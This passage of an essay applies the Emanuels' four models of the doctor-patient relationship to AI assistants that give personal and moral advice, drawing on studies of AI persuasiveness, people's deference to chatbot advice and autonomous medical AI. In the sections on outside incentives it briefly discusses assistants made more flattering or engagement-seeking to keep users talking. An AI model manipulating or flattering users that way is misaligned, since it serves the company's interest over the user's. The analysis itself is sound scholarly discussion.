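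Psychiatrists have more difficulty avoiding contested values. In *Flourishing, Mental Health Professionals and the Role of Normative Dialogue*, Zohny, Savulescu and colleagues (2024) note that antidepressants can reduce some people's interest in sex and that propranolol, a common heart drug also used for anxiety, can affect how people behave towards others. A treatment can therefore relieve a disorder and still leave the patient worse off overall. Judging whether it has requires some view of what a good life contains, and there is no agreed account of flourishing. For patients with controversial views about their own good, Zohny and colleagues propose "liberal" approaches as a practical framework for handling the disagreement.

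McConnell, Broome and Savulescu (2022), in *The Moral Elephant in the Room*, suggest that psychiatrists should by default help patients express their own moral values, and should address the content of those values only in the small subset of cases where a patient's moral views are sufficiently inaccurate or underdeveloped. This makes the interpretive model the normal practice and the deliberative model an exception. The rule answers much of the worry about doctors' differing values, though psychiatrists could still disagree about which patients belong in the subset. A patient who thinks he is entitled to hit his son clearly does, but psychiatrists would be divided over one who thinks a wife should obey her husband.

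### Persuading and imposing

Another objection is that the model may slide into paternalism. The Emanuels answer that a doctor, like an ideal teacher, can persuade without imposing his or her will. Here they use Plato's contrast between the slaves' doctor, who gives orders, and the free citizens' doctor, who explains and discusses.

Plato's example supports them less than they suggest. The doctor who treats free citizens both teaches his patient and learns from him, unlike the doctor who treats slaves. But his aim throughout is to get the patient to comply with the treatment, and Plato's passage does not describe a patient's reply leading him to prescribe something else. A partner in deliberation must be open to changing the recommendation in response to what the patient says. Otherwise, the doctor is only persuading the patient politely to accept a decision already made.

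Patients may also find it hard to resist an expert who argues for a particular treatment, even when the decision is formally theirs. Zohny and colleagues add that some might avoid seeing a doctor if they expect pressure to accept a treatment they don't want. They discuss letting patients say at the start how much persuasion they are willing to hear. A user could likewise tell an assistant, "Give me your opinion once, then drop it." Letting people set this limit themselves is a better safeguard than asking the adviser to judge when persuasion has gone too far, because people disagree about where that point is.

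### What people come for

The remaining objection is that patients visit doctors for treatment, not to revise their values. The Emanuels respond by describing a popular image of the good doctor, found in literature and art, as someone who cares enough to make a recommendation and argue for it. They think this applies to all medical decisions, not only irrational or harmful ones.

Popular images are weak evidence about what patients want on a given day. Someone who needs stitches before a flight wants only the stitches, and even a patient who admires the doctor in a novel may not want her own doctor to ask what she is living for. But the objection also overgeneralises, because patients facing a hard choice often ask, "What would you do?", inviting the doctor's view of what matters as well as of the evidence.

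The last of the six arguments is about skill. The Emanuels admit that many doctors cannot explain the values behind their recommendations or argue for them well. They blame specialisation and the dominance of the informative model, and call for different training and for payment systems that reward time spent talking with patients. If they are right, the shortage of skill is no reason to give up on the ideal, though it is no reason to adopt it either. Training doctors to be more persuasive would also make bad doctors better at imposing their views.

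### What changes with software

An AI assistant has the time that the Emanuels wanted doctors to have. According to Myers and Everett, psychologists who study "artificial moral advisors", supporters also claim that such systems could reach more people, predict the outcomes of different actions, and avoid human biases and emotional ties.

The health-related limit doesn't carry over to a general-purpose assistant. The assistant could instead be limited to values that bear on the decision the user has brought. When the woman asks about the job, it could discuss what adult children owe their parents, but would not question her decision to remain childless unless she made it part of the problem. This limit is as loose as the Emanuels' own, for the same reason, and if a user asked about everything, no area of life would be off limits.

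The objection about varying care applies differently to AI assistants. Patients of different doctors may hear different moral advice, whereas millions of users of one assistant may all hear roughly the same advice. This is fairer in one respect, because a user's treatment no longer depends on whom she happens to consult. But doctors' differing biases partly cancel out across a country. If an assistant tends to favour careers over family duties, it pushes everyone who asks in the same direction, and nobody would notice this from a single conversation.

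Users can change assistants more easily than patients can change doctors, often in less than a minute. But for Veatch's value pairing to work, they would also need to know which values each assistant favours and have a much wider selection. A few companies supply the most capable models, so a user looking for the equivalent of an obstetrician who dislikes unnecessary tests may find three assistants with much the same outlook.

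People may also resist certain kinds of moral advice from software. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, a summary of research by Myers and Everett, Everett says that trust depends on both an AI's accuracy and whether people are comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning it uses. Their participants were especially wary of utilitarian advice, which recommends whatever does the most good overall. An assistant might lose the woman's trust if it told her to move because her higher salary could pay for her father's care and leave money for charity.

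### Artificial moral advisors

Philosophers have proposed several kinds of software for moral advice that differ in how much they leave to the user. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu described an artificial moral advisor that starts from the user's own moral principles, gathers the relevant facts, and tells her which option those principles favour. Someone who cares about animal welfare but has little money could ask it which eggs to buy. This system is closer to the interpretive model than to the deliberative one because it takes the user's principles largely as given.

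Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers thought such a system would leave the user too passive. In 2020 they proposed a Socratic assistant that asks questions and points out contradictions or missing facts, but lets the user reach her own conclusion. It might ask the woman why she thinks a daughter has to stay, then whether her reason would apply if her father were rich, or unkind. Because she would have to do the thinking herself, the assistant would have little opportunity to impose an answer.

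A Socratic assistant can still steer the user through its choice of questions. If it questions only her reasons for staying, she will probably end up doubting them. An adviser who says "I think you should go, because..." at least tells her which conclusion they are arguing for. The Emanuels' deliberative doctor is open in this way, so the Socratic assistant gives up some candour to make the user reason for herself.

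In 2023, Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels proposed another answer, a set of AI conversation partners, each trained in a different moral tradition and arguing from it. The woman could hear a Confucian argument about duties to parents and a Stoic one about what she can control. This would reduce the influence of any single set of values, including a company's. It would help less if she wanted a decision by Friday, because she would have several good arguments but no recommendation.

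All these proposals depend on how people respond to moral arguments from software. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes deferring to an adviser from being convinced by the adviser's reasons. It is sensible to defer to a physicist about the phases of matter, but many philosophers think it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest says so. Someone who defers in this way doesn't come to understand why it is wrong, and gets no practice in judging the next case.

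The Emanuels defend the deliberative model as moral self-development, and distinguish it from paternalism on the grounds that the doctor persuades with reasons. It therefore matters a great deal whether people consider an assistant's reasons. Those who adopt its recommendation and ignore the reasons are closer to the patient who does what the doctor orders.

### Whether people weigh the reasons

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments on this using everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a person has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300.

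In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read advice on six dilemmas and marked on a 100-point slider what should be done. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice did. Whether they thought a person or a machine had written the advice made no detectable difference, even though they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

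In the second experiment, 490 people first asked questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice. For example, it told one participant with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance. This half rated its advice about 71 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other half did. But when the chatbot then gave them sensible-looking advice on the laptop or a similar dilemma, they shifted towards that advice as much as people who had seen only good answers. Answers changed by 18.5 points on average, though this includes movement in either direction, so some of it is probably ordinary inconsistency.

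These results suggest that people respond to the advice itself and pay little attention to the adviser's record. The third experiment tested whether this is because they weigh reasons. The chatbot gave good reasons, absurd reasons, or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons made the recommendation no more persuasive than giving none, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each answer as long as it seems good enough.

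Another possible explanation is that a bare "sell it to him" reminds people of reasons they already accept for keeping a promise to an uncle. Spelling these out would then add nothing, even for someone who was thinking carefully. Reasons might matter more in an unfamiliar case, such as whether to join a clinical trial for the benefit of future patients. Still, a designer cannot assume that an assistant respects users' judgement simply because it gives reasons. It would be safer for the assistant to ask the user what she thinks before recommending anything, so that she has her own view to compare with the advice.

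### How persuasive assistants are

The Emanuels had a human doctor in mind when they treated persuasion as the mild alternative to coercion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade professionally or in competition. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human.

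In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by supplying information. They gave the best human persuaders cash prizes of up to £1,000 and, in most groups, days or weeks to prepare. The table compares the results in percentage points, relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

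| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

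The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner said false things.

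This is a problem for the limit on coercion. Nobody threatened these participants, and the AI gave them reasons, so the conversations would pass the Emanuels' test. But a person given 37 claims in 15 minutes cannot examine many of them. An assistant in the deliberative role should therefore make few claims at a time and give the user a chance to answer each. The restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a coached debater, so an assistant that kept its responses brief would still have something useful to say.

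The experiments on attitudes concerned public policy, and a person's feelings about her father may be harder to change than her opinion on a tax. The fourth experiment came closer to personal values because it asked people to give up something for others. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But a pound is a small amount, and someone willing to give it away might not be willing to give up a job.

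Most of the influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This fading is reassuring for opinions that people can revise, but less so for decisions they make once. If an assistant talks the woman into accepting the job and she signs the contract the next day, changing her mind months later will not help her much. An assistant that has argued for one side of such a decision should suggest waiting a few days if the deadline allows.

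These systems were trying to persuade, but a deliberative assistant should be willing to lose the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies that build persuasive systems could influence debates by choosing which positions their models argue for. With moral advice, a company could do this unintentionally, through small choices in training about what a helpful answer looks like.

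### Whether people follow the advice, and whether it helps

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, on what people do after talking with a chatbot about their own lives. The researchers recruited 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers varied whether the chatbot received a prompt that stressed safety, whether its advice was specific or general, and whether it had personal details about the user.

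Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group. The hobby group's rate makes the 75.6% less striking, since it suggests that many people will report following almost any friendly suggestion. The chatbot may also have advised some participants to do what they already planned. The trial relied on participants' unverified reports.

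Access to personal details raised the rate at which people followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues also used software to rate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each recommendation was, and found that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had acted on the chatbot's advice.

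Following this advice did not make people better off than talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on a problem such as a failing relationship. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so it may only show that people who are ready to make changes tend to feel better.

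The trial did not directly test the deliberative model, because nobody asked GPT-4o to argue about what participants should value. The Emanuels' first argument also concerns moral development, which a well-being questionnaire would not measure. But they describe the good doctor as persuading patients for the sake of their overall well-being, and that benefit remains unproven for assistants. A single conversation with one model, since replaced by more capable ones, cannot settle whether the benefit exists, but it does give an assistant reason to be careful with strong recommendations, because people may follow them whether or not doing so helps.

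### A partner's answer to the job offer

A deliberative assistant would start with the same facts and questions as an interpretive assistant. Suppose the woman says that her career and her father matter about equally, that she could arrange daily care for him, and that she has not told him about the offer because he would only worry. The assistant might reply that she should tell him before she answers the employer, because her plans will change his life and he can still say what he wants, but may not be able to in two years. It would also warn her that he may say "go" to spare her feelings and then be frightened when she leaves.

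If she asks whether she should take the job, the assistant might say yes, provided her father accepts the care she can arrange. It would explain that it gives weight to her having a life of her own after he dies, and that many thoughtful people would put being near a parent first. It would keep this to a few sentences and ask her where she thinks the argument goes wrong.

She may say that her father nursed his own mother at home for six years and has always called it the best thing he ever did. She may add that she has wanted to do the same for him since she was a girl, and had half hoped that someone would talk her out of it. The assistant gave no weight to her wish to care for him, because it had treated the care only as a burden on her. It should admit this and withdraw the recommendation. It could then ask whether the new employer would hold the job for a year.

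## Objections to the typology as a whole: outside interests, care and third parties

The four models make assumptions that may not hold when the adviser is software run by a company. All four assume that the adviser is trying to help the person, and the assistant that withdrew its advice about the job had nothing to gain from whether the user left or stayed. All four also describe a conversation between only two people. The interpretive and deliberative models assume, in addition, that the adviser knows the person and cares about her.

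### Advisers with other aims

Emanuel and Emanuel do mention an adviser who is not trying to help. In their instrumental model, the doctor pursues a goal independent of the patient, such as scientific knowledge or the good of society, and the patient's values are irrelevant. They give two studies as examples. In Tuskegee, Alabama, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972. Its doctors let the men believe they were being treated, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure. At Willowbrook, a New York state institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis to study the disease.

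Emanuel and Emanuel leave the instrumental model undeveloped because the moral condemnation of studies like Tuskegee shows that it is an aberration, not an ideal. That is a good reason to exclude it from a list of ideals. But people also use the models to describe what advisers do, and an instrumental adviser can imitate any of the other four. For example, the doctors at Tuskegee probably looked like guardians to the men they were studying.

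An adviser's relationship with a person is instrumental when an outside goal determines the advice, whatever the person values. Earning money from the person does not by itself make it instrumental. A surgeon who charges for each operation has a reason to recommend surgery, but can still advise a patient against it. An adviser can also appeal to other people's good without using the person. In the breast cancer case, the deliberative doctor appeals to altruism openly, and the patient can refuse.

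Companies can earn money from AI assistants in several ways, each with a different incentive. Subscriptions reward a company when users think its assistant is worth renewing, often because it has helped them. Fees for each use reward long or frequent conversations. Advertising rewards attention, and it could reward particular recommendations if advertisers could pay for them. An insurer that supplies an assistant to its members may want them to make fewer appointments. These incentives do not prove that a company lets income influence the answers, and a company known to do so would lose customers, but users would find such influence hard to notice.

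An incentive to keep people coming back could affect an assistant even if nobody meant to exploit its users. In the experiments on flattery, people trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judges new versions by users' ratings or return visits could therefore make its assistant more flattering while believing the changes made it more helpful.

The woman with the job offer might receive an accurate list of home-care agencies for her father, in which the first agency had paid for its place. Or she might find the assistant so sympathetic that she talks to it about her father every evening and puts off calling him. Either exchange could look like good informative or interpretive advice. An auditor could detect paid influence by comparing answers to the same request with and without a paying advertiser. It would be harder to show that the assistant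 was encouraging her to keep talking, because a long conversation may also be what she needs.

Medical writers have a similar worry about cost-cutting. Campos, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI as Third Agent*, point out that managed care, in which American insurers control which services they pay for, has long given doctors the conflicting jobs of protecting patients and containing costs. They warn that health systems may train language models whose recommendations put savings ahead of care. Insurers or hospitals could then require doctors to follow these recommendations against their own judgement.

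Campos and colleagues predict this but give no example of it happening. A cheaper treatment can be better for the patient, especially if it works equally well and she pays part of the bill. The problem is recommending a treatment to save money while presenting the choice as a medical judgement. Campos and colleagues also expect patients to have their own software, which they could use to contest an insurer's refusal to pay.

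The instrumental model is therefore harder to set aside for assistants than for doctors, who have a professional duty to put the patient first. The Emanuels' deliberative doctor tells the patient, "I am not involved in the study". An assistant could offer a similar partial remedy by telling users when its maker earns money from an option it mentions. Disclosure would help less with the incentive to keep people talking, since that incentive isn't tied to a particular option the assistant could label.

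### Whether an adviser has to care

The Emanuels describe the deliberative doctor as "knowing the patient and wishing what is best". Software might match the doctor in knowing the patient, which depends on what the doctor has learned and how he or she uses it. But wishing what is best for the patient is a motive, and it is unclear whether software can have one.

The case for judging only behaviour received some support from a 2023 study of answers to medical questions on a public forum. Raters found a chatbot's answers more empathetic than doctors'. The physician John Lantos, in *Empathy in the Age of AI*, replies that such ratings mostly measure how well someone expresses empathy. He distinguishes four partly independent capacities:

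- affective empathy, or feeling something of what another person feels;
- cognitive empathy, or understanding that person's point of view;
- communicative empathy, or showing that understanding through words, tone and gesture;
- moral empathy, or letting the person's own view of his or her suffering change how one responds.

Lantos thinks a well-trained language model has fluent communicative empathy but no moral engagement. The ratings fit the first claim, but the second is less certain because moral empathy, as he defines it, is partly visible. If a patient explains that she fears losing her independence more than dying, a tester can check whether the assistant's advice changes. Lantos could rightly answer that revising advice is different from being moved by someone's suffering. But an interpretive adviser mainly needs to understand the patient and accept correction, and neither clearly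 requires feeling anything.

Other kinds of care require a body. Campos and colleagues cite the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman, who counts touching, lifting, steadying and the way one person meets another's gaze as parts of caregiving. An assistant cannot do these things, which matters more in nursing than in helping someone choose between jobs, though even an adviser loses something by not seeing the person's face.

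Campos and colleagues also describe a patient who exchanged friendly messages with "Jennifer" at her clinic about refills and appointments. When she arrived and asked to say hello, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. They ask whether patients in her position mind being misled or mind the relationship itself. If patients mind only the deception, the clinic can solve the problem by saying at the start that Jennifer is software. But if this patient minds the relationship itself, she wanted more from Jennifer than behaviour.

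Motives also matter because patients cannot check most of what a doctor does. They rely on the doctor to care enough to mention options they would not know to ask about, such as a clinical trial or a cheaper drug. Extensive testing could give users a different reason to trust an assistant, but mainly for requests like those in the tests.

The physicians Parsons and Rodman put accountability ahead of feeling in an *Annals of Internal Medicine* article, which UVA Research News summarises in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that clinicians must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome, because AI cannot assume these responsibilities however accurate it becomes.

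Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant, makes a similar argument in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*. In a neurological intensive care unit, she more than once acted on instinct when scans and scores showed no change in a patient, and she believes that waiting would have led to a different outcome. Her cases show that a clinician acting on instinct can notice something the data don't show, but she describes only the times she was right, so we can't tell how often instinct leads to a false alarm. She also argues that someone has to answer for the result when an algorithm is confident and wrong, a point that doesn't depend on the value of instinct.

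Whoever is responsible for bad advice does not have to be the adviser, or have any feelings about the patient. A hospital can pay compensation for a surgeon's mistake, and a company could do the same for its assistant's mistakes. But Ezekiel Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that nobody has settled who will be responsible when medical AI makes mistakes. Until someone does, a user who follows an assistant's advice bears more of the risk than a patient who follows a doctor's.

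Caring can also mean not asking for reasons. A clinician writing for Permanente Medicine describes a patient, John, who had chosen a treatment for his own reasons and did not need anyone to convince him otherwise. The clinician concludes that John needed trust, and describes trust as uniquely human. But a human doctor who insisted on deliberating would have failed him too. An assistant cannot pick up on what John leaves unsaid, but it can help him carry out his choice without asking him to defend it.

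The interpretive model can probably work even if the adviser has no feelings, as long as users can correct the adviser when it misdescribes them. The deliberative model requires more trust, because the adviser tries to change what users value. Users then have good reason to ask who trained the adviser, what its trainers wanted, and who is responsible for its advice.

### Emanuel's case for autonomous AI

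The Emanuels' 1992 ideal was a caring doctor with time to talk. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel wrote about the doctor's role again in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA article co-written with the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Emanuel had for years dismissed Vinod Khosla's prediction that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035.

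The article claims that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: eliciting medically relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. It also argues that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone at a task, a doctor who checks its work will probably make the results worse.

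epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports some of the evidence. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, while doctors using GPT-4 scored 76%. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary care doctors. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better to begin with, but worsened them when the AI was better. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives the article's two explanations. Experts tend to override an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate, and their own skills may decline as they rely on it.

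Most of this evidence comes from simulations, as Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* adds that better performance on a task does not always help the patient. It cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial gave doctors an AI tool, so it did not test AI working alone.

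Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the paper, also have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. This does not refute the studies they cite, but readers should know about it for the same reason a patient should know whether her doctor is involved in a trial.

None of the five tasks is to find out what a patient values. Treatment is judged by whether it follows guidelines, a standard that can conflict with the interpretive and deliberative models. In the breast cancer case, the paternalistic doctor would pass a test based on the National Cancer Institute's advice and the interpretive doctor would fail, although only the interpretive doctor had asked how months of treatment would fit into the patient's life.

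Evidence from diagnosis supports the argument against keeping doctors in the loop better than does evidence from treatment decisions that depend on what the patient wants. A doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis has made a mistake, but one who departs from a recommended treatment because the patient would rather have more time at home may have improved her care, even if a test counts the change as an error. An AI system might itself ask patients what they want, but then the test should measure how well it does so.

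Emanuel told Southwick that empathy and connecting with patients are becoming more important, and that medical schools must change their training accordingly. This fits the 1992 paper if the doctor who talks with the patient can still influence the treatment. But if the doctor can only explain what the software has chosen, the result is close to the fact-value division of labour the Emanuels criticised.

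*AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* describes such an arrangement for predicting disease. Software searches stored data for people at risk and notifies a physician, who finds those people, informs them and discusses how to reduce the risk. The physician has not examined the data and has to trust the prediction.

Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the JAMA article criticises, thinks the article leaves out much of what doctors do. TecnoAndroid explains his "doorman fallacy": people expected automatic doors to make doormen unnecessary, but doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Doctors similarly have to tell patients bad news and help them decide what to do about it. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) grants that AI will eventually learn to make sense of messy real cases, and that reasonable people can disagree about how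 long doctors will keep these other parts of the job. The comparison shows only that automating diagnosis leaves those parts undone, not that software could never do them.

### More than two parties

Greco and Picozzi (2022), in *Understanding the impact of Artificial Intelligence on physician-patient relationship*, consider how using AI in the consultation affects the Emanuels' models. If the AI counts as part of the doctor, there are still two parties, each trusting the other. If it is a separate entity, the relationship becomes lopsided, and the patient needs to know whether advice came from the doctor or the AI.

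Greco and Picozzi describe two new forms of paternalism. In "digital paternalism", the patient defers more to the doctor because AI supports the doctor's judgement. In AI paternalism, the patient bypasses the doctor and lets the software decide. A doctor following the informative model may also use AI to offer so many options that neither doctor nor patient can choose. Greco and Picozzi are more hopeful about the interpretive and deliberative models, because AI could give doctors more time to talk with patients. These are scenarios drawn from 16 earlier publications, not measurements, and a hospital could fill the saved time with more appointments instead.

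Campos and colleagues draw the relationship as a triangle, with patients and their caregivers at one corner, clinicians at another and language models at the third. The models can help the people communicate, for instance by translating a doctor's notes, or replace the conversation between them.

Hugo Campos's experience involved some of both. His elderly father developed a severe itchy rash, and the first dermatology appointment was months away. Campos gave several chatbots his father's clinical notes, blood results and photographs of the rash. The chatbots suggested a link with his father's chronic kidney disease. Campos compared their answers, checked them online and emailed medical professionals. He then changed his father's diet and washing routine and used moisturisers and steroid creams. He had the plan translated into Portuguese so his father could take part in the decision. The rash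 improved greatly within ten days. One recovery cannot show which step worked, or whether the rash was already getting better.

The Emanuels' models can still describe such cases one relationship at a time. The chatbots gave Campos information and recommendations, and he advised his father. But this approach can miss how one relationship affects the next. A doctor who wants only to inform may pass on a list that software has already narrowed, and so steer the patient without meaning to. Someone judging the advice has to trace it back to the point where an option was removed.

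The two-person picture of care was too simple long before AI, because families are often involved. Greco and Picozzi cite a 2004 article by Clarke, Hall and Rosencrance, subtitled *No More Models*, which argues that patients' needs differ too much to fit any basic model. It also argues that models of medical decisions treat the patient as if she were alone, although many patients want or need to involve relatives. Clarke, Hall and Rosencrance would stop sorting relationships into types and work on improving communication.

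The complaint about fit has limited force against ideal types, but the one about families is more serious. In all four models, the woman's father affects the decision about the job mainly through what she or her adviser thinks matters. But he would have to live with the care she arranges, and she may be wrong about what he wants. A family doctor might know them both, while an assistant usually hears only her side. The assistant can suggest that she ask him what he wants, or that they use it together, but none of the models covers what it should do if she and her father disagree.

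In a 1999 paper on treatment decisions, the Canadian health researchers Cathy Charles, Amiram Gafni and Tim Whelan proposed a more flexible set of models. They divided the process into exchanging information, deliberating, and deciding what to do. They also included intermediate approaches between paternalistic, shared and informed decision-making, and allowed doctor and patient to change approach during a consultation. This describes real conversations better than four separate types do. But a single scale from the doctor's control to the patient's would not distinguish an interpretive adviser from a deliberative one, since both leave the decision to the patient.

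## Matching the model to the request

An adviser who can change approach within a conversation needs a way to decide when to change. Emanuel and Emanuel propose the deliberative model as a shared default for doctors. A doctor may follow another model when the circumstances call for it, but should be able to say what those circumstances are.

Emergencies are their clearest exception. A doctor may act as a guardian when stopping to obtain consent could irreversibly harm the patient. The danger of delay justifies this, and the doctor needs no special insight into what the patient values, so the permission ends when the patient is out of danger and able to talk.

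Their exception for the interpretive model is the case of a 65-year-old woman with acute leukaemia. After her first treatment, she clearly decided to refuse reinduction chemotherapy, an intensive course of drugs meant to bring the leukaemia back under control, if the disease returned. It returns a few months before the birth of her first grandchild. She is torn between keeping to her decision and enduring the drugs in the hope of seeing the child.

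The Emanuels think a doctor may act as an interpreter here because the patient's values are clear but conflict. They do not explain why the doctor should not argue for one of the two, as their default would suggest. A likely reason is that the patient is not mistaken to want to meet her grandchild or to want to be spared the treatment, so a doctor who took sides would only be adding a personal preference to hers.

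"Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship" makes an exception in favour of the informative model for one-off visits to a walk-in centre. The number of meetings matters only because it limits what the adviser can learn, so the exception fits a user who types one line and leaves. Read literally, it would also cover almost every other conversation with an AI assistant that keeps no record of earlier ones, even though a user who has written for an hour about her marriage may have told the assistant more than many patients ever tell a doctor.

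### When values, control and knowledge come apart

Agarwal and Murinson (2012) argue in *New Dimensions in Patient–Physician Interaction* that patients differ in three separate ways: how fully they have formed values about health, how much control they want over the decision, and how much medicine they know. They criticize earlier schemes for tying these together, so that a doctor who notices one assumes the others.

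One of Agarwal and Murinson's examples is a business executive who has just learned that he has a rare disease. He is used to making decisions and wants to make this one, but he has never thought about what he would give up for his health. A doctor who mistakes his confidence for settled values may just give him the options, and he may choose far too much or too little treatment. A doctor who sees that his values are unformed may make the decision for him and lose his trust. Agarwal and Murinson would have the doctor spend part of the consultation discussing what matters to him, then let him decide.

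Another patient comes from a culture in which families decide together. Her values are clear and her relatives share them, but she would not settle even a minor question without her family. If a doctor agrees on a treatment with her in private, she may never start it, and the doctor may wrongly conclude that she is being difficult. The doctor can avoid this by including her family in the discussion.

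Knowledge varies just as independently. A patient who has read extensively about his rare disease may know more about it than his doctor, yet still need ordinary advice about high blood pressure. A doctor who falls ill knows the medicine but may struggle to live by the values she recommends to patients.

Agarwal and Murinson say that the Emanuels place their four models on a single line, running from the paternalistic model, with unformed values and little autonomy, through the deliberative and interpretive models to the informative model, with well-formed values and full control. This reading is unfair, because the table in the 1992 paper describes values under the paternalistic model as "objective and shared by physician and patient", which is different from unformed. A woman with firm views about her health can still have a paternalistic doctor, who assumes that her views match the doctor's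 own. Under the deliberative model her values are open to revision, but they can be well formed too. Ranking the models by autonomy has the same fault as Hui's ranking, since each model defines autonomy differently.

Part of the criticism still holds, because the informative model assumes that a patient who controls the decision also knows what she values, and the executive's case shows that this can be false. None of the three exceptions depends on how much the patient wants to decide or how much she already knows. Agarwal and Murinson drew their examples from clinical experience and did not measure how common such patients are, but a doctor can make a mistake with even one such patient.

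An assistant can easily make the same mistake as the executive's doctor. A user who writes "I've read the trials, just give me the numbers" has shown some knowledge and a wish for control, but she may not know what she would trade for a longer life.

### Features of a request

These cases suggest seven features that an assistant can look for when someone asks it something.

| Feature | How it affects the choice of model |
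|---|---|
| Time pressure | If waiting could cause serious harm, the assistant gives an instruction first and explains later, as a guardian would |
| Reversibility | If the user could not undo a step, the assistant has more reason to ask questions or raise doubts before she takes it |
| Whether the user asks a value question | If she wants only a fact or a piece of work, the informative model is usually enough |
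| How settled her values are | Settled values favour the informative model, and unclear or conflicting ones the interpretive |
| What the assistant knows of her | The less it knows, the more it should ask before it interprets or recommends anything |
| Signs of impaired judgement | Intoxication, mania or exhaustion can justify soft paternalism, such as suggesting that she wait |
| Effects on other people | If her choice affects someone she has not mentioned, the assistant has a reason to bring that person up, as in the deliberative model |

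An assistant has to ask whether acting now or waiting would do damage the user could not undo. In an emergency, the damage comes from waiting, which is a reason to act quickly, but when someone wants to resign at midnight, it comes from acting, which is a reason to delay.

The features can also conflict. In an emergency the assistant often knows almost nothing about the user, which would normally be a reason to ask questions, but the user may have no time to answer them. It makes sense to check for urgency first, because using the wrong model for a minute rarely matters when the request isn't urgent. After that, knowing whether the user has asked a value question probably narrows the choice the most.

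A serious threat to other people may give an assistant a reason to refuse. None of the four models covers when to refuse, because they only describe how to advise a person.

### What people ask

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations with OpenAI's assistant. By mid-2025, about 29% of messages sought practical guidance, 24% sought information and 24% asked for help with writing. Requests for guidance differ from requests for information because the answer depends on the person. The qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are the same for every runner of a given age and sex, whereas a training plan has to suit the runner. Looking up the times requires only the informative model. Writing the plan requires some knowledge of the user, but more about her physical condition than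 about her values.

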